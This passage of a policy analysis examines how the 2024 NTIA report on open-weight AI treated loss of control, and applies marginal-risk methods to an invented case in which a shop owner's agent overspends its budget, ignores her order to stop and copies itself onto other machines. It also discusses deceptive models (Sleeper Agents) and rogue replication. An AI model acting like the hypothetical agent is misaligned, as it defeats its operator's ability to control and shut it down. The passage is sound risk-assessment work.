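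In 2026 Tse and colleagues still use the marginal-risk method, judging open-weight releases by comparing them with closed models and existing tools, and they report that most evaluations still fail to do this systematically. They also think a comparison on the day of release is less conclusive than it seems, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and the most capable models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. They propose defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

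## July 2024: the NTIA report's treatment of loss of control

NTIA published its report to the president in July 2024. The report has 50 pages of text and 18 pages of endnotes, and its main discussion of loss of control is seven sentences in one endnote. The main text mentions the subject only in the definitions at the front and in a few later phrases.

The executive summary doesn't mention loss of control. It attributes the possible harms of open weights to misuse, failures of oversight and a lack of accountability, the same three causes NTIA listed when it asked the public for comments in February.

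### The clause and its endnote

The report's glossary gives the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the three examples that NTIA had left out of its request for comments. Items A and B cover weapons and cyberattacks. Item C, the control-evasion clause, is the only one of the three with its own endnote (note 7).

In the note, NTIA resolves the ambiguity in the order's wording by reading the clause as referring to AI systems that evade control themselves. It suggests they might do so through deception, obfuscation or self-replication. The order mentions self-replication only in its reporting rules, not in the clause.

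NTIA calls this risk "as-yet speculative" because, to cause such harm, an AI system would probably need capabilities beyond any known at the time, and it would need wider permissions and more resources than people were then giving AI systems. The agency adds that the AI agents of 2024 could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently, which limited the damage they could do.

NTIA supports its claim about agents by quoting an explainer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the explainer, agents built on language models had played Minecraft and navigated virtual worlds, but were mostly too unreliable for real use, and researchers were often still working on defined tasks such as booking flights. NTIA also cites a 2023 survey of such agents as evidence that people were trying to build better ones. It cites no source for its statement about what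 loss of control would require.

In the middle of the note, NTIA concedes that open models raise "unique considerations" because people can strip out a model's "superficial safeguards", give it more permissions than its developer intended, and use it in settings the developer didn't anticipate. This undercuts the agency's second reason, that loss of control requires permissions AI systems don't usually have, since anyone who downloads a model can decide what permissions to give it. The agency doesn't draw that conclusion and goes back to the limits of current agents.

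The report then says that, because work on agents is at a "nascent stage", it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth". NTIA thus postpones the discussion without saying that loss of control is impossible or unrelated to open weights. Kapoor and colleagues had set aside takeover scenarios in February with the single word "speculative", whereas NTIA gave reasons that anyone could later check against what agents could do.

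The NTIA report's reasons cover what a system can do and what people allow it to do, but not whether it would tend to evade control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* later treated that tendency as a separate condition.

### Three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA looks at marginal risk because it wants to avoid rules for open models that are stricter than the rules for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions, which also apply to benefits:

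1. *It is greater than for closed models.* A risk that arises equally from open and closed dual-use models does not count.
2. *It is greater than for other technology.* The comparison includes products such as search engines, and also AI models that fall outside the order's definition, for instance because they are too small.
3. *It is greater than for weights already released.* Nobody can take published weights back, so a restriction does the most good for models that aren't out yet. This condition matters mainly when the policy under discussion is to restrict availability.

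The agency also warns that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It thinks governments and developers should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

None of the three conditions refers to intent, so a risk from a misaligned system could meet all of them. The "unique considerations" in endnote 7 are the start of an argument that such a risk meets the first condition. The opposing argument is that a flaw that training produces in both open and closed models might be equally dangerous in each. NTIA does not work through either argument.

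The third condition requires evidence that is hard to get for any risk. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and NTIA points out that such studies provide a baseline but can't measure what a future release would add. Evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability has been released. This problem is worse for loss of control than for most of the risks in the report because, according to NTIA, the systems that might cause it did not exist yet.

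### Weapons and cyber operations

NTIA says its chapter on risks and benefits is not comprehensive and covers the main factors it found in the executive order, the public comments and existing research. The part on public safety covers "two discrete public safety risks": that open models might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that they might enable cyberattacks. These are items A and B of the definition. The agency doesn't explain here why item C is missing, so the reader has to remember endnote 7.

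The immaturity of the technology can't fully explain how the report treats loss of control, because NTIA also considered the weapons risk immature. It stated that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons tasks than they could get from the internet. It still discussed how future models might become more dangerous, if developers train them on confidential or specialized data or if they get better at reasoning in several steps. It was unclear how much harder it would be to get weapons information out of a future closed model than to modify an open one. Information might not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA could have discussed loss of control in the same way, by setting out what current systems can't do, what later ones might do, and what researchers would need to find out.

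NTIA had decent reasons to treat weapons risk and loss of control differently. Researchers had begun to test the weapons risk experimentally, and NTIA cites one RAND study of biological attacks in several endnotes. The government also had departments that had worked on weapons for decades. An agency writing about loss of control in early 2024 would have had much less to cite and fewer colleagues to ask. These reasons support a shorter discussion of loss of control, but seven sentences is still rather few.

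NTIA finds the marginal risk in cyber operations unclear and thinks it probably varies with the kind of attack and the attacker's skill. It expects that open weights may help most with phishing and similar tricks in the near term. Hackers already have free tools and may not want to spend time adapting a language model.

One endnote to this discussion cites a 2024 paper reporting that agents built on language models could autonomously exploit publicly known software flaws. Another quotes a finding that some closed models could "autonomously hack websites", including fairly complex break-ins, without human feedback. This is in slight tension with endnote 7, which says that agents could not independently perform complex tasks, unless breaking into a given website counts as a defined task, like booking a flight. The second endnote also quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected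 finding and exploiting flaws to depend on human expertise in the near term. NTIA uses the research only to show what an attacker could do with a model. It does not consider that an agent with these skills might break into a system without being asked to.

Some of the harms in this part of the report are accidental. NTIA mentions "irresponsible" users alongside malicious ones, and warns that a company can introduce security flaws into its own software by building a model into it. Here it relies on a comment from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which distinguishes harms that a model's deployers do not want. An agent that escapes from its operator would be one such harm. NTIA calls these harms easier to prevent than deliberate ones because the deployer would like to prevent them too. That is reasonable for an ordinary software bug but less obviously true of a system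 that hides what it is doing from the deployer, a case NTIA doesn't discuss.

### A second definition, limited to intentional misuse

NTIA defines marginal risk a second time in its discussion of societal risks, such as abusive images, disinformation and discrimination. "As noted above", it writes, its assessment is tied to the extent to which open models "increase societal risk by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or existing technologies, a phrase it quotes from the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. But the agency's own definition, thirteen pages earlier, isn't limited to intentional misuse, and neither are its three conditions. The report therefore contains two definitions, and only the second excludes harm that a system does without anyone intending it.

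NTIA had received both versions from largely the same people. In an endnote to its first definition, it quotes the March comment, which many of the people who wrote the paper had signed. That comment doesn't mention intent. The endnote quotes seventeen filings in all to show that commenters generally approved of a marginal-risk analysis. None of the quotations limits marginal risk to intentional misuse, although AIPGWG's filing had that limit in a footnote.

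The narrower definition probably made little difference. In the same chapter, NTIA discusses harms that can occur without anyone intending them, such as false statements by models (hallucinations) and biased decisions when models are used in lending or health care. It also discusses image models too small to meet the order's definition, because people were already using them to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

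So the agency was willing to go beyond both the definition it had just quoted and the president's when it could point to actual harm. Loss of control was within the president's definition but had no known victims. The agency did not require actual harm consistently, though, since it gave the weapons risk several paragraphs based on what future models might do.

### Other references to control and autonomy

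The main text's clearest statement about human control is in a passage on the benefits of open weights. NTIA expects open models to help researchers with "future alignment issues". It cites Llama 2, which had enabled research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. As in the request for comment, NTIA presents misalignment as something that open weights help people study.

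NTIA qualifies this by saying that open weights could let some developers build or fine-tune systems with no regard for good safety practice, in a race to the bottom. Malicious actors could also misuse models, "increasing challenges to effective human control over highly capable AI systems". The second risk connects open weights with weaker human control, but it depends on someone acting maliciously. It would cover a person who deliberately sets an agent loose, but not a system that goes wrong while a well-meaning operator is using it.

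Endnote 77, the supporting note, cites two sources, neither of which is mainly about malicious users. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, deliberately trained deceptive language models and found that the deception persisted through safety training. The other source is part of a guide to evaluating autonomy by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It covers how much more a model can do after further training and with additional tools. It supports the concern in endnote 7 about what users might add to a downloaded model, but NTIA doesn't cite it there.

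The agency cites *Sleeper Agents* a second time in an endnote to its statement that hostile actors can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning and distribute the modified model. *Sleeper Agents* reports one of the main experiments on deceptive models, but NTIA used it both times to support a point about what hostile people might do.

A few shorter references remain:

- On geopolitics, NTIA warns that rival states could use improved open models to build "adaptive agent systems" and coordinated weapons. The worry is about a government that controls its agents only too well.
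- In its summary of risks and benefits, it asks whether open weights help safety research more than they introduce "new misuse or control risks". It does not define control risks, but at least it names them separately from misuse. It thinks nobody can yet answer this question or the similar ones it lists about weapons, hacking and discrimination.
- It recommends government research on weapons risks, cybersecurity and "risks of human deception". This could refer to people whom AI-generated material deceives, or to AI systems that deceive their operators. The first two subjects match items A and B of the definition, so the third may be what is left of item C. If so, it has kept the deception and lost the evasion of control.

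### The public comments

NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events, and says it based its findings largely on what it heard. It had not asked about loss of control, and no endnote in the report cites a public comment on the subject. Commenters may still have raised it, since the notes quote only some of the filings, and usually only a sentence or two from each.

NTIA does cite organizations that one would expect to care about loss of control, but on other points. One is the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned on catastrophic AI risks. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommended that the government get better at forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive and prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA cites the filing only for its estimate that open models were about a year and a half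 behind closed ones. It cites the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, only for the observation that openness is a matter of degree.

Among other commenters, Unlearn.AI put the lag at six months to a year, Stability AI thought it had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten, and Meta thought nobody could give a general figure. NTIA gives the lag as "months or years". It calls this a "policymaking runway", because the government can watch what closed models do and prepare for open models that will do the same. For loss of control, the runway would begin when a closed system first showed that it could evade its operators, and would help only if someone had tested for that ability.

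Some of the comments that NTIA quotes come closer to discussing loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it was inherently uncertain whether more advanced systems would pose "catastrophic" risks, and that scholars disagreed about how likely those risks were and how soon they might arise. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, wanted developers to release models in stages and to hold back the weights until they were confident about "safety risks and risks of misuse and abuse". Barrett separates safety risks from misuse, but NTIA quotes the comment only to explain what a staged release is.

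Other filings pushed in the opposite direction. SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, warned policymakers not to expand the term "dual-use foundation models" beyond the order's intended scope on the basis of "theoretical capabilities". Control evasion was already in the order's definition, so SIIA was not explicitly asking to drop it, but anyone who distrusted policy based on theoretical capabilities would be unlikely to want a chapter on it. Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, opposed all restrictions on open models. It compared them with past proposals to restrict encryption and argued that they would slow innovation and weaken competition without reducing risk.

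### The recommendation

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks and preparing to respond, and accepting or perhaps promoting openness. The arguments it lists for restriction are that criminals and terrorists would find it harder to adapt models for harmful purposes, and that rival countries would find it harder to build on American work. Loss of control is not among them. The arguments it lists against restriction include damage to transparency and AI safety research, and the risk that investment and talent would move abroad.

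The NTIA report advised that "at this time" the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for models that meet the order's definition. It found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It instead recommended active monitoring, with enough capacity to respond quickly and the option of restricting certain classes of models later.

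NTIA says it could not tell whether the marginal risks of open models were greater than their marginal benefits, because the models were changing too fast. It therefore did not conclude that they are safe. It also argues that a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed to collect. It is unclear whether a proper analysis of loss of control would have led to different advice, since the agency could not weigh even the risks it did analyze against the benefits.

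The monitoring has three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on it. To collect evidence, the government would audit models and run its own research. It would pay particular attention to the most capable closed models, as a guide to what open ones would soon be able to do. It would also keep a portfolio of risks that future open models might pose, in which NTIA specifically includes "unlikely risks". For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each, and work out possible responses in advance. Once an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider acting. Restricting weights would require both significant evidence and marginal risks that substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

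Loss of control would fit easily into this scheme. One of the technical indicators that NTIA suggests is "the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment". NTIA also lists factors that officials might consider when deciding which models to watch, including a model's ability to do tasks it wasn't trained for and its performance in interactions with people. A misnumbered endnote, which seems to belong to this last item, cites the Machiavelli benchmark, a test of how far AI agents sacrifice ethical behavior to gain rewards. Officials could have used these items to start monitoring loss of control, but the recommendation doesn't require them to monitor it.

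NTIA takes loss of control more seriously in a legal endnote than in the main text. Several commenters had argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. In endnote 265, NTIA says that restrictions based on something other than expression would face fewer legal challenges, such as one based on a model's "demonstrated capability to evade human control". The courts would still have to decide which restrictions affected speech, and NTIA never says what would count as demonstrating this capability.

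NTIA works through the scheme for only one risk, weapons. In an appendix, it considers a scenario in which AI models make it easier for "a domestic malicious actor" to build a weapon, and it uses two indicators. The first is how much training a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The second is where the person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop.

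Officials would find the answers by testing open and closed models and consulting experts on the weapon. They would then look up the combination of answers in a grid, which lists up to three measures to consider: restricting access to certain models, restricting the materials, or controlling how customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data. If only someone with a doctorate could build the weapon, and only with heavily regulated materials, officials would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, they would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

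NTIA offers this example only to illustrate the process, and leaves the actual risk cases to specialists. Both of the example's indicators describe a person who wants a weapon, so neither would detect an AI agent acting on its own. Officials would have had to devise other indicators for that, and the agency says the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks from these models or respond to them effectively. Much of its recommendation is about building that capacity, including by hiring people who understand the technology.

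## Applying the marginal-risk steps to an autonomous system

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their framework for intentional misuse, and NTIA thought it too early to discuss loss of control in any depth. It is therefore unclear whether the marginal-risk method is unable to assess an AI system that acts on its own, or whether its users left such systems out. An example suggests that the six steps can cover such a system with one substantive change. Choosing a baseline is a bigger problem, because the same danger can look large or negligible depending on the baseline used.

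### A careless operator

In this invented example, the owner of a small online shop downloads an open-weight model to run as an agent. It keeps refusing harmless tasks, so she switches to a version whose safety training someone else has removed. She gives the agent a budget and access to her cloud account, and tells it to increase sales. A few weeks later, it spends more than she allowed and ignores her instruction to stop. She closes the cloud account, then finds copies of the agent still running on machines she never rented.

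This does not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, because a cloud provider that found the copies could still shut them down. It is also much less severe than the takeover scenarios that Kapoor and colleagues set aside.

The testing organization METR considered a much larger version in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), in which runaway agents build up a population that the authorities can't easily remove. The agents would first need the weights of a capable model, which could come from theft, a leak or an open release. They would then have to earn money, buy computing power, and stay hidden from anyone trying to shut them down. METR identified obstacles, such as an AI agent's lack of legal identity, which makes it harder to buy hardware, but considered none of them decisive.

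A single copy of the shopkeeper's agent that survives for a month is already a problem, even if it never builds a population. It still needs many of the abilities that building a population would require, and some tendency to use them against her wishes. Its weights came from the open release, and the shopkeeper gave it money and access.

### The six steps

In the first step, the analyst names the malicious actors and their resources. This case has no malicious actors. The shopkeeper has resources but means no harm. The agent does the damage, but the analyst doesn't know its motives, so calling it malicious would be an assumption.

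The simplest fix is to ask where the threat comes from instead of who the attacker is. Tse and colleagues already do this, even though they leave loss of control out of the risks they identify. Their term "threat source" covers anything that could trigger a harmful outcome: malicious users, misalignment, human error, and behavior that emerges when a system operates in a complicated environment. The shopkeeper's case has at least two of these. Older safety practice doesn't need an attacker either, since a boiler can explode without anyone wanting it to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes that practice as judging how severe and how likely a harm is, before and after precautions.

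Even with this repair, the analyst has to find out what a misaligned agent's goal is. An analyst who knows that a criminal wants money can guess what he would do with a model, but testing what an agent *can* do won't reveal what it tends to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks of this kind.

The second step, existing risk, is the hardest to complete. Someone assessing biological weapons can subtract what people could already learn from a web search, but there is no close equivalent for a runaway agent. Computer worms have spread beyond their creators' control for decades, yet a worm can't run a business or make a new plan when someone blocks the old one.

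*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has the same problem. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert advice, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes in passing that this applies "somewhat differently" to loss of control, which has no such baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) likewise think marginal risk is better suited to existing dangers that AI worsens than to new ones, such as rogue AI.

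Marginal risk can still be calculated when the baseline is zero, but stating it as a percentage increase is useless because any increase from zero is infinite. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms. One of their examples is a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. The same kind of limit would work for runaway agents.

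The baseline might not be zero. Kapoor and colleagues ask about existing risk without *open* models, so the baseline includes the risk from agents that run on closed models. The shopkeeper could have made a similar mistake with a rented closed model, and OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test in July 2026.

Existing defenses are easier to list. Cloud companies check who is paying, banks look for unusual transactions, and either can cut off a customer. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, so there is often a company to contact. But that company may not know what it is hosting, because the shopkeeper's agent runs on a general cloud platform rather than a dedicated model-hosting service.

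If prevention fails, defenders can turn to incident response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the protocols for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, but finds little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI. The developer can't respond by withdrawing an open-weight model.

Most of the misuse studies failed the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, and meeting it for an autonomous system would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers often measure misuse with an uplift study, which compares how well people do with and without a model's help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such studies of weapons and hacking typically compare the model with internet searches. The shopkeeper's agent isn't helping anyone to do harm, so there are no users to compare, and researchers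 would have to compare systems instead. They could give a stripped open-weight model and a closed model with its usual safeguards the same task and budget in an isolated environment, then count how often each one takes resources it wasn't given or continues after being ordered to stop.

Some of the methods already exist. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by how the released version behaves. They cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. Their triggers for a new evaluation include changes to a model's tools or its abilities as an agent. They are mostly concerned with misuse, but the shopkeeper's case also requires testing a model with its safeguards removed and with access to tools. The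 size of the risk also depends on how many careless shopkeepers there are, which laboratory tests can't measure.

The fifth step, ease of defense, depends heavily on how much hardware a model needs. An image model that runs on a laptop or phone is hard to contain, but a runaway copy of one of the largest language models would need to run on someone else's servers, and cloud providers can check their customers more carefully. That defense will weaken if smaller models become capable enough. Defenders also have the same weights as the agent and can use them to study how it behaves, which they couldn't do with a closed model. But a patch from the developer won't help against a copy that nobody controls.

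The last step, stating uncertainties and assumptions, needs no change. The analyst would have to admit to guessing how often an agent resists an order to stop, how many people give agents money and open-ended goals, how good cloud companies' checks are, and how fast the hardware requirements will fall. Any estimate built on so many guesses would be weak. But the framework is partly meant to show where an analysis is weak. Six of the seven misuse analyses assessed with it were incomplete, and nobody concluded from this that it could not be applied to misuse.

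The paper leaves out autonomy because of its scope, not because of the steps themselves. To apply the steps to an autonomous system, an assessor must reword the one that asks for a malicious actor and, for the step on existing risk, decide which risks count as existing.

### One danger, three baselines

That decision can completely change the answer. NTIA's three conditions for a marginal risk amount to comparisons with closed models, with other technology, and with weights that are already public. The table applies them to the shopkeeper's case, using made-up figures in which ten agents a year escape their operators after a new open release.

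| What the analyst compares the release with | Runaway agents a year in that case | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| A world without modern AI | 0 | 10 |
| The same model, available only through its developer's service | 6 | 4 |
| A world with only the weights already released | 9 | 1 |

Against older technology, nearly all of the risk is marginal, for the reason that made the second step so hard.

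When an open-weight model is compared with a closed one, marginal risk can come only from the developer giving up the power to monitor, patch and withdraw the model. A flaw that training produces in both kinds of model adds no marginal risk. The marginal risk could still be considerable. If the shopkeeper's agent had run on a closed model, the developer could have closed the account and stopped every copy at once, because all of them depended on its servers. To survive, the agent would have had to steal the weights. No confirmed theft of model weights had been publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An open-weight agent would not need to steal the weights, because its owner has already put them within its reach.

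The value of being able to withdraw a closed model depends on whether its developer would notice a problem in time. A developer that never monitors its customers' agents won't know when to withdraw the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which discusses closed and open models together, warns that companies lack rigorous ways to judge how well even their own safeguards work.

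Releasing one more model may add very little risk beyond that of the weights already available. The shopkeeper would probably have downloaded last year's model if this year's hadn't come out, so the new one adds risk only if it is more likely to escape human control or attracts people who wouldn't have used the old one.

A risk must pass all three of NTIA's comparisons to justify restricting weights, so the smallest number in the last column determines the result. A danger could be almost entirely new, and much worse in open models than in closed ones, and still count for little because a slightly less dangerous model was already on the internet.

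There is a good argument for this comparison. Nobody can recall the old weights, so restricting the new ones prevents only one of the ten incidents, and everyone loses the benefits of the new model. An official deciding on a single release should want to know that number. But the comparison becomes a problem when officials or developers make it repeatedly.

### How small increments add up

Suppose the next ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over the one before. The ten incidents a year would become 10.5 after the first release, about 11 after the second and a little over 16 after the tenth, an increase of about 63%. After fifteen such releases, the number would have more than doubled. Every one of these releases would pass a rule that allows an increase of up to 5% over the previous release.

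*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* applies this objection to open weights. It accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but not as the only comparison. It calls a policy of measuring each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope" that could let risk grow exponentially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both warn that increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable by itself. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend calls for a different threshold.

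*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two main choices of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. If developers drift toward the post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

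An open-weight release also changes the baseline against which other companies measure risk. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework named open-weight models as part of the comparison. Some of these policies allowed a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues worry that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. They note that an airline would be unlikely to persuade its regulator to let it relax safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

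European transport regulation compares new systems with existing ones. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art. Because the rule permits no increase in risk, however small, risk cannot build up through a series of small increases. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas older open-weight models remain available after a new one is released.

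### Whether autonomous risk adds up differently

Williams and colleagues argue that the case for comparing a model with its competitors is weaker for autonomous AI risk than for misuse. A terrorist who already has a capable model may gain nothing from a second, but only if he knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and can't do more harm by using the two together. The risk from runaway agents can add up across models. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second such model could roughly double the chance. Several escaped systems might also interact, for instance by exchanging code.

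The doubling is correct if the two chances are independent and the second model adds to the first. With ten such models, the chance of at least one event would be nearly 10%. But the shopkeeper runs one agent, and if she replaces her old model with a new one, the number of agents that might escape stays the same. A new release multiplies the danger to the extent that it brings in new operators, or persuades existing ones to run more agents or give them more responsibility. That seems likely when models are improving quickly, but someone would have to measure it. It is also doubtful that the chances are independent. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may share a few open base models, so one flaw can make all of them fail at about the same time.

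*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is blunter and attacks the whole idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the analogy of a biological laboratory with security so bad that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that the laboratory could not defend itself by pointing out that others were running similar risks.

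In the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, one participant doubted that the distinction between marginal and total risk matters much. The participant argued that there are only three to ten developers at the frontier, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gave the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing the disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%, and with one fewer developer it is still 96%. A company with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe therefore has a marginal risk of about three percentage points.

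The reply is right, but the effect depends on the risks being enormous. If each of the three has a 1% chance, the total is just under 3%, and removing one lowers it by almost one percentage point, so the marginal figure is close to that release's own risk. Someone who thinks the danger from each release is small therefore can't use this arithmetic to argue that one more release hardly matters. They would have to argue that the new model replaces an old one.

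The steady 5% may also not fit runaway agents. METR's scenario is a chain of steps, and an agent that can earn money but can't keep itself running would not complete it. The risk could stay close to zero through several releases, then jump when one model can manage the whole chain. Comparing each release with the previous one works well for detecting a jump, because the release that causes it looks far worse than its predecessor, but works poorly for a slow rise. Since nobody knows which to expect, an analyst has reason to keep a fixed baseline as well as a moving one.

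OpenAI's framework of April 2025 addresses some of this criticism. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also had to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but they don't stop small increases in risk from accumulating unless someone adds up the increases that each company judged not to be meaningful. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about one another's models to make that judgment accurately.

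Williams and colleagues want to keep using marginal risk, which they call generally sensible. Absolute risk is harder to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the shopkeeper's case, a developer could report all three numbers in the table's last column and keep the same baseline year for the first comparison across releases.

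## Whether leaving out autonomy tilted the 2024 conclusions

Leaving out autonomous risk biased a conclusion only if including it would have shifted that conclusion. The main finding of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues was that researchers had not yet measured the marginal risk of misuse. That finding does not depend on anything about autonomous systems. The effect on NTIA's conclusion is harder to judge, because the agency advised the president on open weights in general and recommended not restricting them yet.

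Leaving out autonomy could have tilted that advice in three ways. NTIA might have counted a benefit of openness without the matching risk. It might have asked for evidence that would come too late in the case of the danger from autonomous AI. Or it might have left the government unprepared to notice that danger when it appeared.

### Counting the benefit without the risk

NTIA repeatedly cites safety research as a benefit of open weights. It says open models let academics and nonprofits study how models work inside, how watermarks fail and how to fix vulnerabilities, and that they help with future alignment problems. In its policy discussion, it argues that restricting weights would harm safety research and that promoting openness would support it. By contrast, it mentions loss of control only in an endnote and in one sentence about malicious actors.

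NTIA's treatment is inconsistent as well as uneven in length. Research on future alignment problems, such as AI systems resisting their operators, is valuable only if those problems will arise. NTIA therefore can't treat the danger as too speculative to discuss and still count the full benefit of the research.

Some alignment research, though, is useful whether or not loss of control is a real danger. The Llama 2 work that NTIA cites was about training models on human feedback, which also makes ordinary chatbots less offensive.

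The imbalance probably didn't change the conclusion, because NTIA said it could not yet weigh the risks against the benefits. But it may have changed the impression the report left on officials who read only its discussion of the pros and cons of restricting weights.

A proper discussion of autonomy would also have had to consider that openness helps outsiders find deception in a model, so including autonomy would not necessarily have made openness look worse.

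### Evidence that comes after release

NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted model weights, but it admitted that such evidence might arrive only after release. Together, these positions favor openness whatever the danger, including weapons, because the government could not restrict a model before release if the evidence appeared only afterward.

NTIA proposed auditing the most capable closed models for early warning. It also wanted the government to set criteria for which models to test before anyone publishes their weights. If officials had done both, at least some of the evidence would have come in time.

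The answer works less well for loss of control. If a closed model can explain how to grow a pathogen, so can an open model with the same knowledge. But whether an agent escapes also depends on its safeguards and permissions, which anyone who downloads the model can change. A closed model's good behavior under its developer's supervision is therefore weak evidence of how a similar open model would behave with its safeguards removed. Testers would have to weaken the closed model's refusals and give it tools, which is roughly what OpenAI did in its 2026 hacking test. NTIA cautions that technical tests can't anticipate everything that might happen once a model is "set loose in society".

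NTIA argued that a ban would cut off evidence. That is a good reason to release models that are almost certainly harmless, since outsiders learn a lot from them and the lessons apply to the next model. But it is a poor reason to release a model that might be dangerous, because nobody could withdraw it after learning of the danger.

### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows how much the timing of evidence matters. A developer can release a model now, next year, or never. Each year the model is available brings benefits worth 10, and only two years count. The model has a probability *q* of later causing a loss of 1,000. Release is irreversible, as Kapoor and colleagues say of open weights in general. If the developer waits a year, a test will show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

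Releasing now is worth 20 − 1,000*q* on average, which is two years of benefits minus the expected loss. Waiting is worth 10(1 − *q*), because the developer gives up the first year's benefit and then releases the model only if the test clears it. Waiting is better when *q* is above about 1%.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait for the test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
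| 0.5% | 15 | 9.95 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 5 | 9.85 | 0 |
| 5% | −30 | 9.5 | 0 |

At 1.5%, releasing the model has a positive expected value, so someone who compared release only with a permanent ban would approve it. Waiting is worth almost twice as much as releasing now, because the developer can still decide either way after the test. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open an option value. Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, are the usual starting point for the economics of irreversible choices.

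The advantage of waiting depends on how accurate the test is. If the test never raises a false alarm but misses one dangerous model in ten, the threshold changes only slightly, to about 1.1%. If it instead misses half of the dangerous models, waiting is never the best choice, and the developer should release at once if *q* is below 2% and never release if it is above 2%. The same rule applies if waiting reveals nothing, because the developer then loses a year of benefits without learning anything.

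The best choice also depends on what would happen without this release. If 90% of the loss would occur anyway through other open models, this release adds an expected loss of only 100*q*, and the threshold for waiting rises to about 11%. At a probability of 5%, releasing now would go from the worst of the three choices to the best. Using already released weights as the baseline has this effect.

Nobody knows *q* for a real model, and the losses and benefits here are made up, so the example can't be used to decide whether to release one. It does show that an assessor would need to know how likely the danger is, whether a test would detect it, and how much of the harm would happen regardless. NTIA's endnote on loss of control mostly addresses the likelihood.

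Applying this to NTIA is further complicated because it was advising a government rather than a developer. A government that decides against restrictions this year can still impose them next year. NTIA made this point itself when it said that its recommendation "preserves the option" of restricting future models, but that option doesn't extend to models that developers release in the meantime. Restrictions may also be hard to undo. NTIA warned that they could drive investment and talent abroad, and some of it might not come back.

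### No threshold for loss of control

NTIA worked through its monitoring scheme only for weapons. It set no threshold for loss of control, so a worrying test result would not have triggered any action. Officials would first have had to agree on what counted as worrying, perhaps in the few months before open models caught up with closed ones.

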